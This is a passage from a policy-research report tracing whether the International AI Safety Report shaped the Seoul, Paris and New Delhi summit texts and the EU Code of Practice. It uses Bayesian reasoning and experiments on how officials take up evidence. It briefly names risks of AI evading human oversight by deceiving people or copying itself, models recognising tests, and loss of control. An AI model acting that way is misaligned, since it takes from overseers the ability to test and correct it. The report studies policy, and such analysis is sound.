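In a hypothetical set of 100 clauses like this one, the report caused 30, and 27 of those have a citation. Of the 70 it didn't cause, 42 also have one. The report therefore caused 27 of the 69 clauses with a citation, or 39%, so the citation raises the probability that the report caused this clause from 0.3 to only 0.39.

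Suppose that instead of the citation she finds an internal memo in which a drafter traces the clause to the report. She puts the probability of finding such a memo at 0.6 if the report caused the clause, since drafters don't write everything down, and at 0.1 if it didn't. Of the 100 clauses, she would expect to find memos for 18 that the report caused and 7 that it didn't. The probability that the report caused this clause is then 18 out of 25, or 0.72. The memo is stronger evidence than the citation, even though a causal link is less likely to produce a memo. The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

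| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of it if the report caused the clause | Chance of it if the report did not | Probability of influence if she finds it | Probability if she looks and it isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in the preamble | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Drafter's memo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

If she found both the memo and the citation, and they were independent, the probability would rise to 0.79. They probably aren't independent, since a drafter who wrote the memo would be more likely to add the citation, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. The result also depends on the starting probability, and a sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.4 after reading the memo.

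The last column shows how a researcher can make the reverse error and miss influence that left no citation. On these figures, the lack of a citation in the law lowers the probability to 0.10. But that assumes ministries cite nine out of ten reports they rely on, and the low share of government documents with references in Overton suggests that many cite far fewer. If the chance of a citation were 0.1 when the report caused the clause and 0.05 when it didn't, a missing citation would lower the probability only from 0.3 to about 0.29. A missing memo is also evidence only if the researcher could have seen it. If the ministry's files are closed, her estimate should stay at 0.3.

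Befani's example, whose figures are also only illustrative, covers other types of evidence. It starts with a 0.5 probability of influence. Broad agreement between a report and a strategy would, on its own, raise this to 0.66. Evidence that one organisation gave the other confidential drafts would alone raise it to 0.82, and large amounts of matching text would alone raise it to 0.91. All three together would raise it to almost 0.99 if they were independent, but Befani notes that they probably wouldn't be.

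The arithmetic doesn't make such guesses objective, but it lets critics see which guess to dispute. For instance, if someone shows that ministries often copy stock phrases about AI risk from one another, matching text becomes more likely even without influence, and the result falls. Befani warns that evaluators tend to underestimate how often their evidence would appear without any influence, partly because they forget that other organisations published similar reports.

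### A scale for comparing cases

Records as good as the drafter's memo are rare, and researchers who compare many policies need something they can apply to thinner evidence. They can ask four things about each policy:

1. **Named.** Does the policy document mention the assessment? A text search will usually answer this.
2. **Argued from.** Does the document use a particular finding as a reason for something? A ministry might explain that it wants monitoring because models can sometimes recognise tests.
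3. **Reflected in operative text.** Does a provision that requires or commits someone to do something match the finding? A duty to monitor models after release would count, but a preamble that calls AI risks serious wouldn't.
4. **Traceable to the report rather than to a rival source.** Does a memo, a dated draft or distinctive wording link the provision to the assessment, and is the same evidence hard to explain if the provision came from somewhere else?

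Each step usually takes more evidence than the one before, but a policy can reach a later step without the earlier ones. For example, a law may never mention the report but contain a monitoring clause that closely matches it and that a memo traces to it. A summit declaration may name the report in its first paragraph without committing anyone to anything. Recording all four answers for each policy is therefore better than giving it a single score.

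The scale works best for instrumental use. It would miss conceptual use that hasn't yet changed a rule, and it would count a symbolic footnote only as a mention, even if the footnote helped the law pass.

The fourth step is the hardest because the researcher has to investigate rival influences as thoroughly as the report. Befani points out that evaluators tend to study the contacts of the organisation they care about and neglect everyone else's. For the monitoring clause, the researcher would need to search the ministry's drafts for wording from company policies, safety institute papers and other countries' laws, and ask the drafters about each.

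## Experiments on whether officials act on research

An experiment can separate the effect of research from other influences on officials without tracing each one. If researchers randomly choose which officials hear about a finding, lobbying and news stories should reach the officials who hear about it and those who don't about equally. Any later difference between the two groups comes from the finding or from chance. Researchers have run such experiments with legislators, mayors and civil servants, using smaller pieces of research than a whole assessment.

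### Emails to legislators about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI policy. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The stories included the rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

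The emails also invited legislators to a webinar, and the researchers recorded who clicked on a link to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The ethical version did as well as the one about competition.

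So technical information about AI can get a legislator's attention, but no better than a story can. People promoting an assessment might therefore do as well with one vivid incident from it as with its main findings. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and an aide may have been the one who clicked. The political setting has also changed since 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a later study with Daniel Schiff as corresponding author, used a survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether the early bipartisanship on AI would last. If it hasn't lasted, legislators may now care more about who sent the email.

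### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured what governments did as well as what interested them. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors attended a convention in Brasília run by a national association of municipalities. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 of these mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about raising tax revenue. (The paper's total of 2,150 municipalities includes a separate experiment on beliefs.) A local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes increase compliance. She gave the results of several trials, showed a sample letter and listed the wording that worked.

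Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended the session. They were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for those who didn't attend. When surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, about 32% of the uninvited group used reminders. Being invited raised that share by about 4 percentage points, which scales up to an increase of about 10 points from attending.

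The 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Tax officials in the same municipalities gave similar answers, so the mayors don't seem to have been telling the surveyors what they wanted to hear. The session also didn't affect the use of online procurement, which it hadn't covered.

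It is less clear that the evidence itself persuaded the mayors to act. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and that a plain recommendation might have worked equally well. This matters for AI assessments because they avoid recommendations. The mayors were told exactly what to send and to whom, whereas a reader of an assessment still has to work out what rule would help.

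### American cities and their own trials

Even officials who have good evidence about their own programmes often fail to use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to government. Most of the trials tested a letter or an email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines.

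The cities later used the tested version in only 27% of cases, although conditions for using research were unusually good. The cities wanted the trials and helped design them, legal and political objections had been settled beforehand, and the results concerned the cities' own residents.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had a clear benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm. A later brief with the same title, by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), reports that experts had expected a much bigger gap, 47% versus 11%. The study had so few trials that it could have missed a moderate effect. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest benefits to 38% for the third with the largest, though this could be chance.

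Whether the city had already been sending a similar letter mattered far more. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing letter or email, but in only 6 of the 52 that introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A city that already mails a bill can easily change the wording, whereas somebody has to take on a new letter and keep sending it. Staff do not seem to have forgotten the results, since 14 of the 15 who said they remembered them recalled them correctly. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt more of what worked, they put priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

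Cities were not randomly assigned existing or new letters, so this part of the study is not an experiment, and unmeasured factors may explain some of the gap. The gap did persist when the researchers compared trials within the same city. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the research session seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent reminders, although they note that another model could explain this.

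If AI policy works the same way, officials will more easily add a finding about unreliable tests to a safety institute's existing test procedure than to a new law. This would fit the prediction that findings have more influence when they bear on a decision already under way, though the reason would be partly administrative, because someone already has the job of revising the procedure.

### How officials revise their beliefs

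Between hearing a finding and acting on it, an official has to decide how far to change her mind. Bayes' theorem gives a standard for comparison:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's estimate − old estimate)

*k* is the variance of her own estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Suppose she expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 points and a study finds 6. If the two variances are equal, *k* is one half and she should raise her estimate to 4. If the study's variance is three times hers, *k* is one quarter and she should raise it only to 3.

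In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared how officials, aid agency staff and researchers revised their beliefs with how a perfect Bayesian would, mostly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw a result of randomly varied size and precision, and then assigned probabilities again. They revised their beliefs more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect Bayesian would, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than those of officials.

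Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news in their separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, on studies of early childhood programmes. The officials wanted the information enough to give up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see a study's results. But they also underrated precision. One study had about 11 times as many participants as another, so by the Bayesian standard it should have counted about 11 times as much relative to their prior views, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all.

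The Brazilian officials gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than studies from the United States. This is some evidence against the idea that research is more salient to officials when it comes from conditions like their own. The evidence is weak because the experiment used studies from only three countries and none from Brazil.

Presentation can also change how officials judge a finding. In an experiment described in the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, 191 US federal employees said how much hypothetical government programmes were worth. When a programme's impact doubled, they valued it only 33% more. Showing two programmes side by side raised that figure to 59%. Only 13% of the employees invited took part, and people may answer differently when the money is real. Vivalt and Coville found that participants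 took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval.

An AI assessment expresses much of its uncertainty in words or as disagreement among experts, and none of these experiments tested how officials respond to uncertainty in those forms. If officials treat verbal caveats as they treat confidence intervals, they will remember a finding, for example that models can recognise tests, but forget how sure the researchers were. The effect of a preference for good news is harder to predict for AI, because a minister who already wants to regulate may welcome evidence of danger.

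### How far the results carry over to AI assessments

The policies in these experiments were cheap and uncontroversial. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were not politically sensitive. A rule that makes companies test and monitor their models costs money, and those companies will argue against it. A Brazilian mayor also has considerable power to adopt a policy alone, while an AI law passes through ministries, committees and negotiations where one persuaded official can easily lose.

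The research presented to the mayors was also simpler. It found that a particular letter raised compliance by about 12%, and the mayors could decide whether that was worth the cost of sending it. The International AI Safety Report covers many risks, and for most of them nobody has run trials comparing possible rules. If a short session with a ready-made policy raised adoption by around 10 percentage points, a long report without one would probably have a smaller effect on any particular rule.

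However, the experiments may understate what an assessment can do, because they measured the effect of a single email, session or trial. Officials who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report engage with it for much longer, and because thirty governments back it, leaders might give it some of the priority that the American city employees wanted from theirs. Hjort and colleagues point out that their study couldn't capture conceptual use, which might take longer than the two years they followed the mayors.

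Some mayors changed a policy after hearing about research, even though nobody required them to, which weakens the most cynical view, that officials want research only for show. But the American results suggest that better evidence alone is unlikely to lead to better policy.

### What an experiment on an AI assessment could look like

The Brazilian trial shows how to experiment with research that is already public. Hjort and colleagues randomised who was invited to hear about the studies of reminder letters. The secretariat of an AI assessment could randomise invitations to briefings in the same way.

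There are too few national governments for a useful trial of whether briefings change policy. Suppose 30% of governments would adopt a monitoring rule without a briefing and 40% would with one. A trial would need about 700 governments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every invited government attended, and the UN has 193 members. There are enough US state legislators, but briefed legislators would pass some of what they learned to unbriefed colleagues in the same legislature, which would make the effect look smaller.

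A better design would vary what each official hears. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer prepared research briefings on 16 pending bills and presented four of them, picked at random, to each of about 75 state legislators, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. An experiment on the 2026 International AI Safety Report could do the same with a dozen of its findings. If officials who heard about unreliable tests later proposed more amendments on monitoring than officials who heard about other findings, general enthusiasm for AI policy couldn't explain the difference. The researchers would need to match each finding to a kind of amendment in advance, so that they couldn't later pick whichever pairs happened to fit.

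A second experiment could test whether the assessment adds anything to the studies it summarises. Officials would read the same finding, but the researchers would attribute it at random to the International AI Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel, a national safety institute or the original paper. All four would need to have reported the finding. Another group would get a recommendation with no evidence, which would address the question that the Brazilian trial left open. Everyone would then edit a draft rule on testing. The researchers would compare the edits and ask participants again some months later what they believed. The University of Warwick's *Policymakers Lab*, which invites public servants and politicians from around the world to take short online surveys, might be able to supply participants.

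Even if the label made no difference, an assessment could still matter by bringing the finding to officials who would never have read the original paper. If the label made a difference only in countries that had helped produce the assessment, this would be good evidence that legitimacy matters, especially if the researchers had asked officials beforehand how fair they thought the process was. But officials take no political risk when they edit a mock rule, so researchers would still need process tracing to find out whether the same officials stood by their edits once companies and other ministries objected.

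## What summit declarations took from the assessments

Governments have met at three AI summits since the first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. They named the report in two of the texts they adopted at Seoul in May 2024, but left it out of the declarations from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. It is hard to trace any promise they made at these summits to a finding in the report. The best candidate is a plan they announced at Seoul to work out when an AI model's risks become severe, but that plan more likely came from AI companies' own policies.

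Summit texts suit the four-step scale because they are short, dated and public. Their verbs also help, because in diplomatic usage a government that "welcomes" a report approves of it, while one that "notes" it only acknowledges that it exists. Summit promises are political, though, and nobody can enforce them. The European Commission classed the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

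### Bletchley as a baseline

No edition of the report existed in November 2023, so the Bletchley documents show what governments were willing to say about AI risk without it. In the Bletchley Declaration, which the AI Safety Summit (2023) adopted on its first day, 28 countries (including China) and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They expected this harm to come from deliberate misuse or from failure to keep AI in line with human intentions, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A later declaration that lists the same risks may be repeating this one rather than drawing on the report.

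A week before the summit, the UK also published its own discussion paper on what the most advanced AI could do and what risks it posed, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Officials could therefore use the discussion paper as a scientific basis for their wording.

The planned report appears in two documents that the UK issued as chair. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the countries present "agreed to support" the report's development. In the Chair's Summary, all of them "welcomed" it. "Welcomed" is warmer than the verb ministers used for the finished interim edition six months later, but the UK was describing how other countries received its own proposal, before there were any findings to object to.

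The Chair's Summary also lists proposals that participants wanted to discuss again, including one that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, perhaps once its capabilities reached certain thresholds. Governments had therefore seen the idea of capability thresholds half a year before the interim edition.

### Three texts from Seoul

The Seoul summit is the best place to look for the report's influence because the interim edition came out days earlier and the UK, which ran the report's secretariat, co-chaired the summit. The declaration's drafters could have read the interim edition, and some had probably seen earlier versions.

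The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May. Its main text doesn't mention the interim edition. The leaders welcomed the updated AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and said they looked forward to the final report of a UN advisory body on AI. They also continued to support a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 had published before Bletchley.

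The report does appear in the declaration's annex, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which also sets out the same leaders' ambition for a network of safety institutes. The leaders said they intended to use scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". No other summit text comes so close to promising instrumental use. But the leaders were describing future use, and they didn't cite a finding or name any policies. "Where appropriate" also leaves each government free not to apply the assessments to any of its policies.

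The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, was not among them. The ministers wrote that they "note" the publication of the interim edition and look forward to the final one. They also resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports about AI risk.

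The two texts use different titles for the same assessment. The annex uses "International AI Safety Report", the name of the later editions, while the ministers used the interim edition's title, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. A search for only one title would miss half of the mentions at Seoul.

### Where the Seoul thresholds came from

The ministers went well beyond Bletchley in describing severe risks. They said AI could pose such risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe if not reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

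The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had committed to work together on severe risks. In their own, softer wording, the ministers "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration".

These topics fall within the scope of the interim edition, which summarised evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on technical methods for assessing and reducing those risks. But the scope is so broad that almost any statement about AI safety would overlap with it. The interim edition and the ministerial statement both mention copyright and environmental damage, for example, but that isn't evidence of influence. The Bletchley Declaration had already listed most of the risks the ministers named, in less detail. The ministers also left out cybersecurity, one of the two fields that had worried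 governments most at Bletchley.

The interim edition made no recommendations, so the plan for thresholds could not have come from one either. Research can help show how likely a model is to assist a weapons programme, but how much of that risk a country should tolerate is a political choice.

The companies' promises at the same summit match the plan much more closely. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, even though China's government did not join the ministers at the summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how the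 company would stay below them. If the company couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or release the model.

*New voluntary commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the commitments in full, so readers can compare their wording with the wording the ministers used a day later.

| | Companies, 21 May 2024 | Ministers, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What a threshold marks | Severe risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" | Risks that would be severe "without appropriate mitigations" |
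| What to consider | Capabilities, "implemented safeguards", "deployment contexts", "other relevant risk factors" | The same four, in the same order, with several additions |
| Deadline | Frameworks published by the Paris summit | Proposals ready before the Paris summit |

The matching list of things to consider is the strongest sign that the two texts are connected. Separate groups of drafters could easily both mention safeguards and deployment, but would be less likely to use the same phrases in the same order. Britain and South Korea had negotiated the commitments with the companies and also chaired the ministers' meeting, so the same officials may have worked on both texts. The comparison doesn't show which text came first.

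The companies' thresholds predated the summit. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework, which sets such levels for its own models, in 2023. The forum post describes the Seoul commitments as basically a promise to write "responsible scaling policies", which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had. The ministers' plan at Seoul could therefore have developed from company policies and the discussion at Bletchley, without any influence from the interim edition.

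The report might still have contributed. The ministers twice paired a call for action on severe risks with a call for more empirical data, once about models that can act with little supervision and once about risks in general. This resembles the evidence dilemma in later editions of the report. Officials might have learned such caution from a summary of unsettled research, but they might just as easily have learned it from their own scientists. Only a dated draft or a drafter's recollection could show which.

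The assessment also gave the companies' commitments some authority. The UK's press release introduces Bengio as the interim edition's lead author and quotes him welcoming the promise to halt dangerous models. He added that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitments. He was speaking for himself, but a reader could easily have mistaken his approval for the report's.

Some developers had published safety frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in a discussion linked to the summit observed that these frameworks often set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI autonomy. The Paris statement did not include the governments' plan to set their own thresholds.

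### Paris

The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before leaders met in Paris. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention that edition. In it, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only kind of AI risk they mentioned was to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see.

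The Commission showed drafts of the statement to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February, so much of the drafting took place before anyone outside the project could read the finished report. But the paragraph on safety also stayed the same during the twelve days when delegations could read the report. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January, the day after the report's release. The safety paragraph in that draft matches, word for word, the one in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which circulated on 7 February, and the one that governments endorsed.

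But timing can't explain why the drafters didn't mention the report at all. They could have noted that it existed without reading it, and the ministers at Seoul, including France's, had written that they looked forward to it. The interim edition had been public for eight months. The drafters also mentioned the UN Scientific Panel, which did not yet have members or agreed terms. Governments reaffirmed their commitment to create it, "as outlined in the Global Digital Compact".

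That phrase may explain why the UN body was easier to include. Every UN member state had already been able to object to the Compact, so the drafters could reuse its wording without reopening debate. The International AI Safety Report did not have the same standing with most of the countries in Paris. This fits the idea that legitimacy matters, though it may only show that diplomats prefer to reuse text that other diplomats have approved.

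The French hosts also had other priorities. The summit covered AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Its results included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction". An assessment with many pages on such risks was unlikely to feature in her statement, however good its evidence.

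A shared subject can be misleading evidence that an assessment influenced a declaration. The 2025 edition discussed environmental damage, and governments in Paris then welcomed an observatory to study energy use, but the proposal for it was already in the draft of 30 January. Nick Moës, director of the think tank The Future Society, told Transformer that the proposal was in line with recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit.

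The United States and the UK did not sign the statement. According to British press reports cited in The Wire's *Paris AI Summit*, Downing Street said it had been unable to agree to all of the text and would sign only what was in Britain's national interest. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the Americans disliked language about strengthening international cooperation on AI governance. Transformer's reporters had expected the Trump administration to object to the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

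None of these reasons concerns the science. Britain had commissioned the report and still housed its secretariat, so its refusal to sign can't be read as a rejection of the report. Nor can the refusal be explained by the statement leaving the report out. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, complained that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, but he was not speaking for the government.

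### New Delhi

The second full edition came out in February 2026, the month of the summit in India. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration mentions neither this report nor the UN Scientific Panel, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

The summit declaration recognises or takes note of at least nine voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI, and a playbook on training workers. Its section on security calls for industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit as a shift from safety as the organising idea towards spreading the use of AI and its benefits for development.

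One sentence in the New Delhi declaration seems to derive from the Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley in 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, 27 months later, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and dropped the urgency, though researchers had produced far more evidence about those risks in the meantime.

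Timing again does little to explain why the declaration doesn't name the report. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft from 10 February that is almost the same as the final text and doesn't name the report either. The changes in the last nine days were mostly corrections of grammar and spelling. If the 2026 edition influenced the declaration, it must have done so earlier, through officials who had seen drafts of the report, and the influence isn't visible in the wording.

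Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the UK, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States had declined to back the 2026 edition of the report, so the hosts might have lost an important endorsement if the declaration had named it. Brookings reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal global governance of AI. The drawback of such wide agreement was that the declaration included no binding steps, as Agence France-Presse pointed out in a story that the Daily Sabah headlined *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

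As at Seoul, the summit produced a separate set of voluntary promises. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists these New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments among the summit's tangible results. Safety may therefore have moved from the governments' declaration into other documents, where a researcher who read only the declaration would miss it.

### The UN Dialogue

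The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, leads to a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated declaration, so it can't be judged in the same way. If the co-chairs praise the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report, that will show what they wanted on the record, just as Britain's claim that everyone at Bletchley welcomed the plan for Bengio's report showed what Britain wanted as chair. The "common understandings" due in 2027 will be a better test of the panel's influence.

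### What diplomats could agree on

Summit declarations may record whatever the governments present could accept, with little influence from the science. The overall trend supports this reading. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that reliable testing of models had become harder, and in the same month governments endorsed a declaration that did not mention risk.

| Text | Parties | How it refers to the International AI Safety Report | Uses a finding as a reason | Most relevant commitment |
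|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | No reference (no edition yet) | No | Build a shared scientific understanding of risks |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Only in the annex | No | Support for safety institutes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Intends to use it to guide policies | No | The same intention |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | "Note" | No | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risks |
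| Paris statement, 2025 | 61 countries, by The Wire's count, and others | No reference | No | Keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN fund | No reference | No | None on risk |

The number of parties explains part of the pattern. The two Seoul texts that name the report came a day apart, under the same chairs and after the same interim edition. In the leaders' annex, eleven parties said they would use the report to guide their policies, while the twenty-eight parties to the ministers' statement only noted it. But the annex was about the science of safety, so the leaders had more reason to discuss assessments than the ministers, whose statement also covered innovation and inclusion. Bletchley is harder to explain by the number of parties, because twenty-nine, including China, agreed there on stronger language about risk than any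 later summit produced. The host's priorities probably mattered at least as much as the number of parties.

The other reading is that being named in a declaration matters for the assessment's future, even if it does nothing for the declaration's policies. Governments that publicly expect a next edition will find it awkward to stop supporting it. Summit support clearly mattered at the start, since the report exists because of Bletchley. At Seoul, the ministers' most definite response to the interim report was to ask for the full edition and promise to work on later ones.

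The Paris declaration's omission of the report provides a rough test of this reading. If the report had needed a mention in every declaration to continue, the omission should have harmed it. Instead, the team published its first short update eight months later and a second full edition in February 2026, with more than 30 countries and international organisations still nominating advisers. The work depended on a British secretariat and on governments' willingness to send people, and neither required a mention in a declaration. One year is a fairly weak test, though, because a loss of political attention could take longer to affect the budget.

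A mention in a declaration can also help officials who want to cite the report in a policy paper. Officials in the eleven parties to the Seoul annex can point out that their own head of government agreed to use it. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain no such agreement, so officials in countries that joined only those texts can't make this argument.

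## The drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice is better suited to process tracing than the summit declarations. Governments negotiated the declarations behind closed doors, and outsiders saw only a few late drafts. The Code's drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, often with notes on what they had changed and why. In the second draft, they cited the International AI Safety Report as one of four international documents that recognised the risks on their list. But for almost every provision that resembles the report, the evidence supports another source at least as well.

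### A voluntary code under a binding law

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI, a Dutch group that took part in the drafting, calls signing the Code the "default and straightforward" way to show compliance. Companies may also prove compliance by other means.

The Code's copyright rules apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and its transparency rules apply to all except some open-source developers. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only a small number of companies.

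For the first year the Commission could not penalise companies that broke these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them. This makes the list of systemic risks in the safety chapter important, because it determines what signatories have to test for.

The Commission's AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups, one of which Bengio chaired. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters clearly had access to the International AI Safety Report, which is necessary for it to have influenced them but doesn't prove that it did. The first full edition came out after the second draft, but this does little to rule out earlier influence, because Bengio knew what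 was in it long before.

### The citation in the second draft

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) ends with a list of what its drafters drew on: existing best practices, nearly 430 submissions to a consultation, a workshop with AI companies, the G7's code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, the Bletchley Declaration and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself". The draft never mentions the International AI Safety Report, although the interim edition had been public for six months.

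This omission is stronger evidence than a missing citation in an ordinary law would be, because the drafters were unusually open about their sources. It still isn't conclusive, since the list also includes "outputs from relevant government and standard-setting bodies", which could cover a report that the British government published. Bengio may also have felt awkward about citing his own work.

At that stage the drafters had chosen six systemic risks without publishing their reasons. They asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave the criteria the drafters said they had used. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Others concerned how fast the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a model's developer could assess the risk.

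One criterion, "coverage", was whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognised the risk. The drafters' examples were the G7 code, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and an OECD paper on the future risks and benefits of AI.

On the four-step scale, the drafters named the report and, in a loose sense, argued from it. But they relied on its coverage of certain risks, and they did not cite any finding about how likely or severe those risks were. A reader could check that coverage from the table of contents. The other three documents would probably have satisfied the criterion without the report.

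The list of risks appeared before the criteria, which raises a further doubt about whether the criteria shaped it. The drafters may have applied the criteria privately from the start, or they may have written them afterwards to justify a list they had already chosen, in which case the citation was symbolic. They also had a legal reason to cite such a source, since Article 56(1) of the Act calls for the Code to take international approaches into account.

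### Comparing the lists of risks

The drafters cut the list from six risks to five in December 2024 and to four in March 2025, and the final text of July 2025 kept those four. The table shows each version alongside the risk chapters from the two editions of the report published by then.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft and final text, 2025 | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 |
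|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The same | The same | Dual-use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks |
| Control of AI | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research | Separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | No separate chapter | No separate chapter |
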